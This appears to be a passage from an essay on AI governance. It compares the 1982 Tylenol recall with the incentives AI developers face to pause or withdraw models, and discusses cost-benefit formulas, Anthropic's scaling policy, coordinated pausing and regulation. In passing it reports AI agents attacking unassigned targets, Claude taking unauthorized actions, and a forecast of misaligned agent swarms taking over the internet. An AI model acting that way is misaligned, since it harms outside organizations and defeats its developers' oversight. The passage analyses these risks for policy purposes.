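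In suits of this kind, plaintiffs also blame the developer, alleging negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Johnson & Johnson could blame a poisoner. An AI developer can likewise blame a criminal who misuses its model, though people will ask why its safeguards didn't stop him. It can't blame an outsider when its own agents attack targets that nobody told them to attack. That situation is closer to McNeil's in 2008 and 2009, when the company's own products were at fault and it responded slowly and, with Motrin, secretly.

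Customers also reacted differently. Tylenol's buyers feared for their own lives, and most of them stopped buying it. In the break-ins of summer 2026 the victims were other organizations, so companies that used Claude or ChatGPT to write software had little reason to stop. Anthropic's shares had a record-breaking debut that November even though its models had caused some of the break-ins, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A stock market debut does not measure customer demand, but investors evidently did not expect customers to leave. Most of the sales Burke gave up were already lost, but an AI developer that halts a popular model will usually lose sales it could have kept.

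### Income, substitutes and repairs

Johnson & Johnson could have survived without Tylenol, but Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their revenue from their models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in revenue, nearly all of which depends on Claude. Anthropic could suspend one model and still earn revenue from the others, but suspending all of them would put it out of business.

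If income from other products makes a halt easier, Google should find stopping easiest, because it has an enormous advertising business. Yet *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, while Anthropic was delaying its next model. Google may have judged those models safe, but being able to afford a halt evidently isn't enough to make a company order one.

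Developers are better placed to offer substitutes, since they can often return customers to an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a company that delays training has no comparable substitute to offer.

Whether stopping is right also depends on whether people have a substitute. In April 2021 federal health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots. Fortune (2021) argued that the case was "nothing like Tylenol." The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said he would not have paused vaccinations while the disease was spreading so fast. Someone who gave up Tylenol could take another painkiller, but someone who missed a vaccination might catch a deadly disease. Amodei makes a similar point about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and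 he expects AI to speed up such cures. If he is right, a long halt in AI development would also lead to deaths, which the withdrawal of Tylenol capsules did not.

The two cases differ even more in how easily the problem can be fixed. Tylenol capsules began returning to stores, with seals, after about ten weeks. Some AI faults are just as easy to fix. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But nobody has a known fix, as the seal was for tampering, for a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but a board will agree to a ten-week halt to add foil seals much more readily than to a two-year halt for research that might fail.

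### Rivals and retrieval

Anacin-3 and Datril gained customers while Tylenol capsules were off the shelves, but shoppers could go back to Tylenol the next time they needed a painkiller. An AI developer that paused could find it harder to catch up, because developers increasingly use each model to build the next one. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei called his company's six-week delay, equal to half of a three-month lead, "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

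So far, a delay of a few months has evidently been survivable. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei later estimated the company had lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Yet in September Karpf, who is no admirer of Amodei, still described Anthropic as winning the race, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Delays could become riskier if models learn to build their successors without human help, since a small lead might then grow very quickly.

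AI developers' clearest advantage over Johnson & Johnson is in recalling a product. The company could not get every bottle back, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, from everyone at once. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes a range of responses to a danger found after release, from limits on particular users or uses to complete withdrawal. It urges developers to keep control over access so that they can carry out these responses.

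Their proposal did not cover models whose weights the developer has published, because nobody could enforce the restrictions. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, copy it, or train it to ignore its safeguards. Unlike bottles of Tylenol, the weights never run out. Stolen weights are just as hard to get back, which is one reason Anthropic gave for improving its security before training a more powerful model.

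### A hosted model after a public incident

The rule for stopping can show how much these differences matter. The earlier version assumed that stopping removes all the danger. That was nearly true of Tylenol but often isn't true of AI, so the right side needs another factor, r, for the share of the danger that stopping removes:

K + M + D < r[p(L + B) + E]

As before, the left side is the cost of stopping and the right side is the expected cost of continuing, in liability (L), lost brand value (B) and harm to others (E).

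Suppose a hosted model brings in $2 billion a month and has just caused a well-publicized incident. The company has no product to buy back and nothing left to reveal, so K and D are close to zero. The repair takes half a month, and three-quarters of the revenue continues because customers use an older model, so the lost sales, M, are $250 million. If a second incident would cost the company $10 billion and switching the model off eliminates that risk, stopping is worthwhile even for managers who care only about money once the chance of that incident, p, exceeds 2.5%. The threshold in the Tylenol illustration was about 4%.

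The numbers are invented, but the comparison is fair. The Tylenol case is a reasonable guide when the public already knows about the harm, an older model is available, and the repair is quick. Under those conditions, one can expect a developer to stop, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o rollback.

The threshold depends heavily on how long the repair takes and whether the company still controls the model. If the repair takes six months, M rises to $3 billion and the threshold to 30%. If the repair is quick but the company has published the weights, so that stopping removes only a tenth of the danger, the threshold is 25%. The company might then reasonably conclude that it would lose customers by halting and protect hardly anyone.

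### A training run whose danger is only a forecast

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to train a model that some of its researchers consider dangerous. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and customers are waiting for the model. A six-week delay would cost $10 billion, mostly because sales would come later and the company's lead over rivals would shrink.

The company can't lose more than it is worth, so L and B together are at most $1 trillion, however many people a disaster hurts. If six weeks of safety work removed all the danger, the delay would pay off financially if the chance of a disaster that destroyed the company were above 1%. But six weeks would probably remove only part of the danger. If it removed one-tenth (r = 0.1), the threshold would be 10%, and a company that put the chance at 5% would train on schedule.

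Concern for other people changes this only if managers expect enough harm. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If managers weigh $300 billion of harm to others equally with their company's own losses, the threshold falls from 10% to about 7.7%. If they expect $10 trillion of harm, it falls to about 0.9%. Two equally conscientious managers could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how bad the worst case is. Burke's colleagues didn't have this disagreement because they all knew that another poisoned capsule could kill someone.

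For an indefinite halt, M approaches the value of the whole company, so only a very large E could justify halting. The rule therefore predicts that developers will sometimes delay but hardly ever stop. That prediction has been about right so far. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken by the start of September and reported that "neither is stopping."

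Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that a developer will act on a forecast, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But the company gave up little that its customers could see. It had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continued during the delay.

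The new 14-day wait is also modest, and Anthropic can still use a new model for safety work during it. Amodei recommends a longer wait, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, so the waits would add only 84 days in total.

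D can be negative when the danger is only forecast. A painkiller maker that admits to a fault frightens its customers, but a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful the model is, so the announcement itself can bring a reward. Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to investors. A month later, Amodei presented the delay as an example for others. Anthropic's shares rose that morning, but the rise is poor evidence of a reward because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day and some funds had to buy it.

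Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so outsiders cannot check whether it was delayed. The prospectus is some evidence that it was, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was probably real.

### The pledge to pause

If a company can't be relied on to stop when the time comes, it can try to bind itself beforehand. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements such policies share.

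Anthropic dropped the pledge before having to keep it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, explains the change as a collective action problem, in which what is best for everyone isn't best for each company acting alone. The overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In the rule's terms, r is small when a company pauses alone and could even be negative.

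An AI developer can argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing, because a catastrophe might hurt the same people whichever company caused it. Johnson & Johnson could not have made this argument, since withdrawing Tylenol protected Tylenol's customers whether or not the rival brand Datril stayed on sale. The developer's argument has some truth, but it is also very convenient for the developer. If every developer reasons this way, none of them will pause, including those that would prefer to.

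Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also commits Anthropic to delay if there is strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither commitment applies in a close race against companies with weaker safeguards, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) kept an appendix on competitors.

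Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to agree with most of it. They point out that the old pledge was never absolute. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since that would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Carmakers that delay a recall have much the same motive. Williams and Freund conclude that a company does better to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it will not honor.

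The strongest case against dropping the promise to pause is that breaking it by releasing a model without adequate safeguards will bring public anger and perhaps regulators. Without the promise, the backlash is weaker. A real pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have pushed others to solve the collective problem. Publishing a report that describes the risk as too high and then continuing would not have the same effect.

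According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some now consider such commitments worthless. In a defense that Semafor quotes from TIME, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company said in June that it would pause if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. The promise requires nothing of Anthropic unless every serious rival agrees.

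### Slowing down together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already suggested a way around the problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause similar work until they had adequate safeguards. Developers could be held to this by public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or law. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

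The idea of AI developers slowing down together became popular in 2026. By the start of September, the leading developers had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Axios considered "pacing" a milder term than "pausing". The Los Angeles Times reported that more than 1,000 industry leaders had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, probably the same one.

Amodei's essay that month set out three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training."

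OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too, which supports Amodei's belief that one company's example can lead others to follow. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a halt, however. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that the developers have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Elon Musk supported Amodei but expected little change in research itself, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. If he is right, developers will keep building the models but release them later.

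Some people reject a slowdown altogether. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused one because "whoever wins AI wins." Chinese state media saw the idea as an American attempt to hold China back. Politis' *«Θα μπορούσε να σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that many investors regard AI as the opportunity of a generation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that strict rules would favor companies rich enough to help write them, and that nobody has explained who would control the regulator. This last objection is serious, but it gives no reason to think developers will stop themselves, because it concerns who should have the power to stop them.

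Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," and he now wants a law that would let the authorities block a model's release and, in some cases, its training or internal use. The law would also make every leading developer wait before using a new model to improve the next. Johnson & Johnson likewise wanted a federal packaging rule that would bind its competitors, but a seal cost only a few cents a package, while Amodei's proposal would delay his competitors by months.

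The European Union already has part of this power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The FDA had no such power over Tylenol in 1982. The Commission's power applies to models on the European market, so it would probably do little about the training of an unreleased model. But a developer that expects an order has a reason to withdraw its model first, as Procter and Gamble did with Rely.
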